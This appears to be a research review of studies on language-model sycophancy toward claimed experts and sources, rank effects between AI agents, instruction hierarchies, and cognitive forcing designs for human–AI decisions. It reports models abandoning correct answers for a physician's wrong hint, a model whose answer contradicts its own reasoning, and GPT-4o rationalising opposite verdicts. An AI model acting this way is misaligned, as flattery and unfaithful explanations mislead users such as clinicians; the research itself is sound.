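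One of the models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got 54% of one set of medical questions right without a hint. A wrong hint from a first-year student lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points, while the same hint from a physician lowered it by 36. A correct hint from a physician raised it by 38. The model also became more confident in its answers when a physician's wrong hint misled it.

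Following a physician can be reasonable for a model that is right only 54% of the time. Whether this deference improves decisions depends on how often real physicians are right on the questions they bring to the model, which these experiments don't measure.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), a follow-up with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, found that accuracy fell to between 15% and 34% when a wrong hint was attributed to a physician, while the same attribution to a first-year student had almost no effect. The exact drop is uncertain because the paper says it tested only questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, but gives a starting accuracy of about 60% rather than 100%.

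Users who claim to be experts themselves seem to have much less influence. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this on 14 open models with about 42,000 factual questions. Users described themselves as experts in the question's field, experts in a different field, or not experts, and then gave their answer. Changing the description changed the models' accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, whether the user's answer was right or wrong.

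All 14 models did better when the user suggested the right answer and worse when the user suggested a wrong one. The most damaging wording presented a wrong answer as shared by the user and the model ("We think the answer is X"), which lowered accuracy by 29 points to 28%. The next most damaging attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert, which lowered accuracy by 16 points. Among outside sources, another AI had the least influence when it was right, and less influence than an expert when it was wrong. Larger models were better at resisting wrong suggestions but no better at recovering from their own mistakes.

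*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models, including the larger commercial models GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. The researchers attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user claiming to be a domain expert. In seven of the models, the verified source overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. The user's claim had a smaller effect in most models. Gemini-3.1-Pro didn't give wrong answers more often in either case, so a capable model need not defer. The main comparison didn't include a user without credentials, so it can't show how much the claim of expertise added.

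Shapira and colleagues found a similar order in four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. A wrong answer attributed to a credible source, such as a professor or textbook, changed the models' answers far more often than the user's belief did. The user's belief had more influence than a friend's or stranger's. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. The models also followed a source more often as the accuracy stated in the prompt rose from 20% to 90%. Shapira and colleagues varied the source but not the user's credentials.

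These studies suggest that a named expert usually influences a model more than a user who claims to be an expert. The reason is unclear, since a user can make up an expert as easily as their own credentials. Kumar and Chopra note that developers increasingly train models to judge a user's claims on their merits, and this training may not carry over to claims from other sources. The prompt in the radiology test also presented the doctor as someone other than the user, so the result might not apply to a user who writes "I am a doctor".

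How much a model defers also depends on where the expert's claim appears in the prompt. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it, without changing the wording, increased deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points.

### The cost of a model that doesn't listen

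A model that ignored everyone would never adopt a user's mistake, but it would also reject every valid correction. People who can veto an AI's decisions face the same trade-off.

Shapira and colleagues tested models on questions where the suggested answer was right half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic. But Opus 5 was also much less likely to revise its answer for a credible source, even when the revision was warranted (27% compared with 98%). Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less responsive to credible sources.

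Sycophancy and deference to reliable sources partly depend on the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues identified the 1,000 weights that most supported sycophancy and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy and left general abilities about the same, but the models also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for the weights behind deference to reliable sources, about a third were the same ones. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples found 70% to 85% of the original weights again, so the sets behind the two kinds of deference overlap but are far from identical.

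The results from Kumar and Chopra fit this partial overlap. The researchers removed patterns of internal activity linked to deference to sources or to users. In the open model Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by only 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and agreement with a wrong user by 42. Developers may therefore be able to reduce deference to users without making a model ignore reliable sources, but the simple instructions that Shapira and colleagues tried didn't achieve this.

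The better model for a second opinion distinguishes good corrections from bad ones. A test that includes only wrong suggestions can't identify that model, because a model that rejects every suggestion would get a perfect score.

### When one model outranks another

Rank also affects how models respond to each other. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, two models separately rated how positive a movie review was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then learned its partner's role and rating and could revise its own rating. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 toward its partner's.

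Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Others combined it with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. In the unequal pairs, one model was a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee".

| Pair | Roles | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | First is senior | 24% | 59% |
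| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None given | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First is senior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Second is senior | 77% | 74% |

When both agents were copies of the same model, the roles created a gap of 35 percentage points in deference. In the mixed pairs, making the newer model, GPT-4.1-nano, senior halved its deference, but making GPT-3.5-turbo senior changed almost nothing. A senior role might therefore also lead an agent in a team of AI agents to ignore a useful objection.

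Barkett concludes that differences in capability matter more than status, because GPT-3.5-turbo deferred at about the same high rate whatever its role. The data don't establish this, since the comparison changes both the model being measured and its partner, and GPT-3.5-turbo may just revise its ratings more readily. When the roles were equal, GPT-4.1-nano also deferred to the weaker model 76% of the time, compared with 43% for a copy of itself. Two copies probably give the same rating more often, and when they do, neither can move toward the other. The thesis also gives inconsistent trial counts, with 50 per condition in the plan but about 500 in the results.

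The design came from a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues. Pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, and each person was falsely told that their partner held a different rank. People who believed their partner ranked higher deferred more, although military rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles. Similarly, the art experts in Hou and Jung's experiment had more influence on questions about triangles.

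The language models responded much less to credentials. In a pilot that described only the partners' credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.23). The large gap appeared only when the prompts also stated whose judgment took precedence. Barkett suggests that models follow explicit instructions about rank without picking up the social cues that people use. But all the roles concerned expertise in judging reviews, so the experiment didn't test whether models defer to an irrelevant rank, as people did in Berger's experiment. The physician's influence in the medical experiments also shows that a title alone can strongly affect some models.

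### Whose instructions count

AI companies also rank people on purpose, to decide which instructions a model follows when they conflict. OpenAI sets out its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that the higher level should prevail in a conflict. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a page by the University of California, San Francisco, links to the December 2025 version of the Model Spec and lists the levels, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer and user. Root and system rules come from OpenAI. Developers are the businesses and programmers who build products on its models.

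Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules at the top, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. They can change the defaults below these rules. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one, although a default policy discourages abuse. Text from web pages or files has no authority of its own. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, ranks such "untrusted data" last in authority and notes that the model ignores instructions in it by default.

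Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts Anthropic first, then operators (businesses that build on Claude), then users, as a rough order of trust rather than a strict hierarchy. Claude should treat an operator somewhat like a fairly trusted employer, and a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn Claude against them. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

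In both systems, rank mostly depends on a person's role in the conversation. A user doesn't gain OpenAI's authority by claiming to work there, and under the constitution, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Expertise doesn't raise a user's rank either, although a user's profession can affect which answer is appropriate.

### Obeying an instruction and agreeing with a claim

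Following an instruction is different from accepting a claim as true. A hospital that deploys a model can require it to list findings in a table, even if a radiologist would prefer prose. That authority doesn't make the hospital's statements about a patient's scan more accurate. A model can also draft a report at a radiologist's request while pointing out that the diagnosis looks wrong.

A source with little authority to give instructions can still be very persuasive about facts. OpenAI ranks search results and other tool outputs lowest in its order of instruction authority, yet Shapira and colleagues found that answers from a lookup tool were among the most influential claims they tested. A model could therefore refuse a command hidden in a web page but accept a false claim from the same page. Rules about whose instructions take priority don't prevent that second error, so designers have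 to test for it separately.

It can be hard to tell from a model's output whether it agrees with a verdict, because a fluent explanation may show only that the model followed the request. Chappidi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain both a positive and a negative AI verdict on the same report. For one report, it cited a small defect in an artery as a sign of a clot when explaining the positive verdict, and called the same defect too little for a definite diagnosis when explaining the negative one. In other cases, though, it pointed out a likely mistake in the verdict it was supposed to explain.

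When Joswin and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, they found that a model's answer could contradict its own reasoning. In a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, Gemma-2-9B correctly worked out that the patient's urine would contain little bicarbonate. After a physician's wrong hint, it repeated this reasoning but chose the physician's answer, which listed high bicarbonate. The model still produced the correct reasoning in this case, although Joswin and colleagues argue that such hints erase the correct answer from its internal activity. A doctor could catch the contradiction by reading the reasoning, but would see only agreement in the final answer.

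## Does forcing people to think reduce overreliance?

Designers use cognitive forcing functions to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment, these functions reduced overreliance but didn't make people more accurate overall, apparently because they also followed fewer of the AI's correct answers.

The technique comes from medicine, where researchers have had mixed results with it.

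### From cash machines to diagnosis

A forcing function originally meant a design that prevents a mistake by blocking the next step. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, give the example of a cash machine that hands over the money only after the customer has taken back the card, which stops even distracted customers from leaving the card behind.

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, applied the idea to diagnosis in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He argued that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors can prevent many of them by monitoring their own thinking. A doctor learns which situations tend to mislead and prepares a routine for them. Some routines apply to every patient, such as ruling out the worst possible cause first, while others apply to one condition.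 For an ankle injury, for example, the checklist by Ely and colleagues warns of a break at the upper end of the calf bone, far from the ankle.

*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes safeguards against medical error that differ in how strongly they constrain people. At the strong end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that staff there can't give one by mistake. Explicit if-then rules are weaker, and encouragement is weaker still. A cognitive forcing strategy is a mental routine, so it can't physically block a mistake and works only if the doctor remembers to use it. The paper lists no published examples for several of these strategies, including ruling out the worst case.

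Checklists can push doctors to think further about a diagnosis. Ely and colleagues proposed a general checklist for any diagnosis, lists of possible causes for 46 common complaints, and checklists of pitfalls for particular diseases. The general checklist includes a diagnostic time-out, when the doctor asks "Why can't this be something else?" and imagines that the diagnosis has turned out to be wrong. A checklist is a true forcing function only if the doctor must go through it before settling on a diagnosis.

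Ely used the checklists of causes in his own clinic for two years. One patient, a 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease, still felt breathless after treatment had cleared her wheezing. The checklist for breathlessness prompted a blood test, and a scan then showed clots in her lungs. Ely and colleagues warn against reading too much into this case, because many other checklist reviews changed nothing and many led to further tests that came back negative. A prompt to reconsider can also make a doctor doubt a correct diagnosis.

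They also doubted that the success of checklists in aviation would carry over to diagnosis. Pilots have a natural pause before takeoff, read the list aloud as a team, and can see whether someone has released a lock. A doctor usually diagnoses alone, sometimes over months, and nobody can see whether the doctor has really considered an alternative.

### Tests on doctors and students

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested whether teaching these strategies helps. They gave 145 medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases: stopping the search after finding one diagnosis, and favoring a common diagnosis over a rare one. Another 46 had no seminar. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed test cases on a computer.

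The seminar made no significant difference. In cases with two correct diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for the second one. When the correct diagnosis was uncommon, 45% of each group found it. The trained students also didn't become overcautious. When there was no second diagnosis, 64% of them named one anyway, compared with 77% of the others. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, and the researchers assigned students by their training rotation instead of at random.

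Training people weeks in advance is also a weak test of forcing, which should act at the moment of decision. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, intervened closer to that moment. They wrote ten cases designed to trigger particular biases and randomly gave half of their participants a checklist called SLOW. Its letters stood for prompts to ask whether they were sure, look for what was lacking, consider the opposite and think of the worst case. These participants had to complete the checklist on screen after each case before they could continue.

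Participants given the SLOW checklist solved 2.8 of the ten cases on average, and those without it solved 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The checklist group took about 25 minutes in total, not significantly longer than the 23 minutes the others took, so some may have just clicked through the prompts. About three quarters of the volunteers dropped out or gave unusable answers. That left 76, fewer than half of the 168 planned, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

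O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 doctors and students, most of whom used SLOW, to think aloud while solving the cases. These participants liked the tool and felt it made them more careful and accurate. Some did propose safer plans after considering the opposite, even when their diagnosis was still wrong. But the contrast with the trial shows that people's sense of having thought harder is poor evidence that they decided better.

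Other results are more encouraging. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which mental health professionals diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately in written cases after learning about thinking errors and ways to counter them. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 experiments with 2,732 participants. Without three experiments in which participants trained with the tool first, the gain was a small 0.20 standard deviations, meaning an average person using a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one. The analysis covered reasoning tools in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of forcing.

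Clinicians still recommend cognitive forcing, sometimes only for selected cases. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* suggests a diagnostic time-out when a patient treated for asthma doesn't improve as expected. The doctor would ask whether the patient has asthma at all before adding another drug.

### A meal, a simulated AI and five ways to show its advice

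Buçinca and colleagues adapted cognitive forcing to AI advice, where software can withhold the AI's answer until the person has done something. Their participants saw a photo of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten. They then picked a replacement that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavor from another list of about ten.

Each meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest, so the first choice had a clear answer. The best replacement was harder to guess because it depended on a calculation. Using a database of flavor molecules, the researchers defined the similarity of two ingredients as:

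flavor similarity = molecules found in both ÷ molecules found in at least one

They then ranked the replacements by the harmonic mean of flavor similarity and the percentage of carbohydrates removed. A harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high, so a replacement with almost no carbohydrates but a very different taste would score badly.

The researchers scripted the AI instead of training one so that they could control its mistakes. It correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates in nine of every twelve meals (75%). In the other three, it failed to recognize that ingredient and suggested replacing the next-highest source, which contained few carbohydrates. For example, if a plate held rice, chicken and peas, the AI would overlook the rice and suggest replacing the peas. Participants could catch this mistake by comparing the photo with the AI's list of recognized ingredients.

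The AI's explanation consisted of that list and four possible replacements, each with its estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity. Some participants worked without AI. The others saw the suggestion and explanation in one of five ways:

- The explanation design showed everything immediately.
- The uncertainty design did the same and added the AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was unsure.
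- The on-demand design showed the suggestion only if the participant clicked a button.
- The update design asked for the participant's own answer first, then showed the suggestion and allowed changes.
- The wait design displayed a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before showing the suggestion.

Buçinca and colleagues counted on-demand, update and wait designs as cognitive forcing. In the on-demand design, people had to click to see the AI's suggestion, and the researchers expected people who had asked for advice to pay more attention to it. In the update design, people answered first and might then want to know why the AI disagreed. In the wait design, people had to pause before the suggestion appeared and might form a guess that they could check against the explanation. Software can enforce the click, the first answer or the pause, but people can still accept the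 suggestion without thinking.

The analysis covered 199 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers had excluded another 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each worker answered 12 scored questions in each of two rounds, with a different design in each round. The researchers chose the designs at random from the six above and three exploratory ones whose results they didn't report. The workers received $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work, and the best performer in each of three batches got another $3.

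### Fewer wrong suggestions accepted

The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrates. Buçinca and colleagues combined the two designs without forcing into one group and the three with forcing into another. The percentages are averages adjusted for differences between participants, so they don't always add up to exactly 100%.

| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forcing |
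|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: person made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| All questions: person chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation found the right ingredient in only 8% of meals, compared with about half for people without AI. Cognitive forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost, so people would still have done much better on these meals without the AI's advice.

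Forcing lowered overreliance from 64% to 48%, while other mistakes stayed about as common. People who resisted the wrong suggestion therefore seem to have usually found the right ingredient instead of choosing another wrong one. Some people who agreed with the AI's wrong suggestion would probably have made the same mistake alone, so both figures overstate how often the AI misled people. This should affect both groups similarly, because the researchers assigned the designs at random.

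Forcing helped less with the whole task, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people made both choices correctly 9% of the time with forcing, 3% with explanations and 18% without AI. The difference between forcing and explanations was significant. Overreliance on this measure fell from 30% to 26%, but that drop was not significant.

Dividing these percentages by those for the first choice suggests why. In all three groups, people who had found the right ingredient chose the best replacement only about a third of the time. Forcing seems to have helped people notice the ingredient the AI had overlooked, but not choose a good replacement for it. The AI's explanation couldn't help with that because it listed replacements for the wrong ingredient.

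There were no significant differences between the on-demand, update and wait designs. About 45 people used each design, and each person saw only three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

### More right suggestions lost

Participants answered 57% of all questions correctly with forcing and 56% with explanations. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would improve overall performance, but their results didn't support this.

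If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but made almost no difference overall, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. The researchers didn't publish accuracy for those questions, but their other figures allow an estimate. The AI was right on 75% of the questions and wrong on 25%, so:

accuracy when the AI was right = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy when the AI was wrong) ÷ 0.75

This gives about 72% with explanations, (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75, and about 67% with forcing, (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75. In the veto formula's terms, forcing raised the correction rate *c* from 8% to 27%, but also the wrongful override rate *w* from about 28% to about 33%. Out of 100 questions, people gained about five right answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right.

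These figures are approximate because they come from adjusted and rounded averages. Rounding alone could put the loss anywhere from 3 to 7 points, and nobody tested whether it was statistically significant. *w* also has a slightly broader meaning here than in a real veto, because people could miss a right answer by never asking for it in the on-demand design, or by sticking with their first answer in the update design.

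Both groups did much worse than the AI, which was right 75% of the time. With forcing, people corrected 27% of the AI's wrong answers, but they also gave wrong answers to about a third of the questions the AI got right. To outperform the AI at that correction rate, they would have had to keep that share below 9%. Reducing overreliance further would have helped, but underreliance caused more errors. Out of 100 questions, they got about 18 wrong when the AI was also wrong and about 25 wrong when the AI was right.

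Whether forcing helps overall also depends on how often the AI is right, so the same forcing function could help people with a weak AI and hurt them with a strong one. If forcing always added 19 points when the AI was wrong and subtracted 5 when it was right, it would help only with an AI that is right less than about 79% of the time. Rounding could put this limit anywhere between 75% and 84%, and *c* and *w* would probably change with a different AI.

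Later papers often omit that cognitive forcing produced no overall gain. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, summarizes the earlier findings as showing that stricter forcing "improved objective decision quality at the cost of subjective usability", but decisions improved only when the AI was wrong. It also says that users had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, though none of the three designs required this.

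The AI's mistakes in this experiment may also have been unusually easy to correct. They were visible in the photo, and anyone who knew that rice has more carbohydrates than peas could fix them. The AI also failed on meals that people found easier. By the same calculation as above, people without AI were right on 49% of the meals the AI got wrong, compared with about 40% of those it got right. By contrast, a radiologist whose AI misses a faint tumor may be unable to see it even after looking again. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task with low stakes, but they expect the results to generalize because experts also use mental shortcuts.

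### What people thought of the designs

After each set of questions, participants rated statements about the system from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| I trust the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| I would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
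| I found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

People found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the explanation designs. They also trusted the AI and liked the system less, but these differences could be due to chance. They didn't find the task harder with forcing, and they clearly preferred AI help, even with forcing, to none. People rated the version without AI as the most complex, even though it had the fewest features, so the complexity ratings may partly reflect how hard the task felt.

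Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Their main evidence is a set of correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted it less and liked the system less did better. Those who found the task more difficult were also better at identifying the right ingredient.

The correlations don't show that forcing has to be unpleasant to work. A skeptical person would probably give the AI a low trust rating and reject more of its wrong suggestions, whatever the design. People also gave their ratings after answering the questions, so those who had noticed the AI's mistakes had good reason to trust it less. Lower trust may be a sign that forcing worked, at least with an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time.

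The ratings also don't measure the full burden on users. The wait design could add six and a half minutes to a set of 13 questions, including the practice question. Paid participants tolerated this delay for one short session, but a professional would face it on every case, every day. The researchers expected people to resist such systems and suggested using the most effective forcing functions only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

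### Who benefits from forcing

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helps some people more than others. They measured Need for Cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking) with four questions and split participants into a high and a low half. Earlier research had found that people with high scores benefit more from demanding software features, so the researchers worried that forcing would widen an existing gap.

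| | High scorers, explanations | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, explanations | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI's choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| All questions: right ingredient | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

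When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think significantly helped both groups find the right ingredient. Only the high scorers improved significantly on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. Their overreliance also fell significantly. It fell less among low scorers, and that drop could be due to chance. Neither group became significantly more accurate over all questions.

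The researchers concluded that forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy thinking and may therefore increase inequality. The evidence for this is weak. They tested each group separately, but a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other don't prove that the gains differ. On the whole task, high scorers gained 9 points and low scorers 3. Each of the four averages has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 6-point difference between the gains could well be due to chance. On the simpler measure, the gains were similar, at 21 and 17 points.

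If the gap between low and high scorers is real, it seems to arise when people choose a replacement. With forcing, low scorers noticed the AI's mistake almost as often as high scorers did, but then found the best replacement less often. Helping people with that choice might reduce the gap more than additional forcing would.

The high scorers also followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often than the low scorers did, which is surprising if overreliance comes from avoiding effort. But the low scorers made far more mistakes of their own. When the AI was wrong and explanations were shown, they chose a different wrong ingredient in 38% of cases, compared with 16% for the high scorers. Some of them may have paid little attention to either the photo or the AI, so their lower apparent reliance may not mean they were more careful.

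With forcing, high scorers also trusted the AI less, liked the system less and found it more complex. These differences were all significant, while low scorers' ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that designers could use stricter forcing for people who get less enjoyment from thinking, since they might benefit more and still accept it. But the low scorers only had to click a button, give a first answer or wait 30 seconds in a short paid task, and they might object to anything stricter.

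## When does cognitive forcing fail?

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did worse than people without AI. Researchers have since tried forcing in psychiatric decisions, logic questions, office writing and long conversations with chatbots. Some of the forcing steps had no effect, while others led people to reject good advice or helped less than showing them more of the AI's answer.

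### No effect on a biased AI's influence

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with advice from a biased AI. None of the study's three forcing steps reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced. The steps failed particularly among people with a low Need for Cognition.

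Cognitive forcing may fail to catch an AI's bias because bias rarely shows in a single case. Suppose an AI rates Black patients as more dangerous than white patients with the same history. A clinician who sees only one patient's rating has nothing to compare it with, so thinking about it for longer may only produce reasons to agree.

An earlier experiment on a similar decision suggests that the form of the advice matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, which required no extra step from participants,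 their decisions stayed unbiased.

### Rejecting good advice along with bad

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested whether changes to a language model's advice help people tell good advice from bad. Four hundred online workers answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT (the admission test for American law schools) and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong about half the time.

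One group saw plain advice with an explanation. The other three saw a modified version:

- The disclaimer design added a reminder to verify the information.
- The highlighting design marked words in red or pink if the model had been unsure of them.
- The implicit answer design gave the argument for an answer but not the answer itself. For the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation.

The table shows the results for the logic questions. It covers only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

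| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Rejected right advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance. Underreliance seemed to rise in both groups, but this could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and it required the least effort.

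The drawback of withholding the answer was clearer in the jar task. Given plain advice, people moved at least slightly toward the AI's estimate in 91% of the cases where this would have helped them and 85% of those where it wouldn't. With implicit answers, these figures fell to 67% and 57%, because many people ignored the advice completely. People with implicit answers moved more than halfway toward the estimate 45% of the time for both helpful and unhelpful advice. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken for their first answer. Bo and colleagues suspect that the missing calculation didn't seem worth the effort.

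None of the designs made people significantly more accurate. On the logic questions, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% with advice, but would have been right about 50% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Rejecting wrong advice improves the result only if the person has a better answer, and most people didn't have one. They also couldn't tell when they had gone wrong. Their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the AI's advice than after they made the right choice.

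The group given plain advice also answered alone first, which is itself a forcing step, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a second step. Because it used only two logic questions, the pattern may partly reflect those questions.

### Part of a solution compared with all of it

De Jong and colleagues (2025) also withheld part of the AI's answer. In two experiments with 264 and 210 people, their partial explanations showed some of the AI's solution and left people to work out the rest. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers with a partial explanation than with none, but complete solutions reduced this reliance even more. Comparing partial explanations only with no explanation would therefore have made forcing look successful.

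A complete solution may work better because people can check each step, whereas a partial one makes them solve part of the problem themselves. This would fit five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (731 people in total), in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone.

### Adding wrong text to a right answer

People writing with an AI can combine its answer with their own instead of choosing between them. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* with 34 employees at their own company. The employees wrote replies to eight questions about topics such as parental leave and travel. For each question, they had a policy document and a suggested reply from Flan-T5-XXL, a Google language model from 2022, or from a version of it trained further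 for such conversations. Four of the eight suggestions were hallucinations, meaning plausible replies that the document didn't support.

Each employee had one of three forcing steps on half of their questions. Some had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's, others had to read the document before seeing the question, and the rest saw the passages most similar to the AI's reply highlighted. The highlighting seems closer to a reading aid than to forcing, since people could ignore it.

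On a six-item quality checklist, replies averaged 5.8 when the AI's suggestion was accurate and 4.3 when it was a hallucination. None of the steps significantly reduced this drop. There may have been little overreliance left to prevent, because employees used text from only 13% of the hallucinated suggestions, compared with 92% of the accurate ones. The hallucinations also always appeared with the same four questions, which may have been harder. For one of them, the correct reply was to say that the writer didn't know and that the customer should ask a manager.

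Some people added the AI's wrong text to a correct reply. For a question about booking a hotel for a private trip, the AI wrongly suggested that the employee could pay with the company credit card. One participant kept that sentence and added the real rule, to use a personal card, so the reply gave both instructions. Ashktorab and colleagues see this as a possible drawback of forcing, but they don't compare how often it happened with and without a forcing step.

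Forcing on one question might also affect the next. On questions without a forcing step, employees who had to write their own reply first on other questions used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. The researchers suggest that people were saving effort after writing replies themselves. With only 34 employees across three groups, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If it is real, it complicates the researchers' recommendation to use forcing only when the AI is unsure, because people would again switch between cases with and without forcing.

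The paper also reports that people who underrelied on the AI wrote some of the best replies. This result is doubtful because it depends on classifying 19 of the 34 employees as having ignored accurate suggestions. If employees used 92% of those suggestions, they ignored only about 11 in total, which is too few for 19 employees to have each ignored one.

### Six designs for planning meals with diabetes

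Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six designs for advice on planning meals with diabetes. Their 108 participants, 18 for each design, answered 20 questions. They answered each question alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time with one of these additions:

- a text explanation
- a visual explanation
- the AI's confidence, next to an estimate of the person's own
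- a request to rate their own confidence and guess the AI's
- questions from the AI that asked them to reflect on its suggestion
- a chart comparing their past performance with the AI's

Seeing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy, but rating confidence and answering the AI's questions did not, although both demanded more active thought. People also found the AI's questions less easy and less useful than a text explanation, giving the questions an average rating of 3.9 and the explanation 5.4.

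Chen and colleagues think the more demanding designs overloaded people, but their evidence is weak because their combined measure of consistency and mental load didn't differ significantly between the designs. The groups were also small, which makes it easy to miss a gain.

The paper is also inconsistent about its findings. Text explanations improved accuracy according to its summary, but visual ones did according to its results section. It also attributes a significant loss of trust to the AI's questions, but the results table lists that loss under the performance chart. It consistently reports the gain from showing the AI's confidence.

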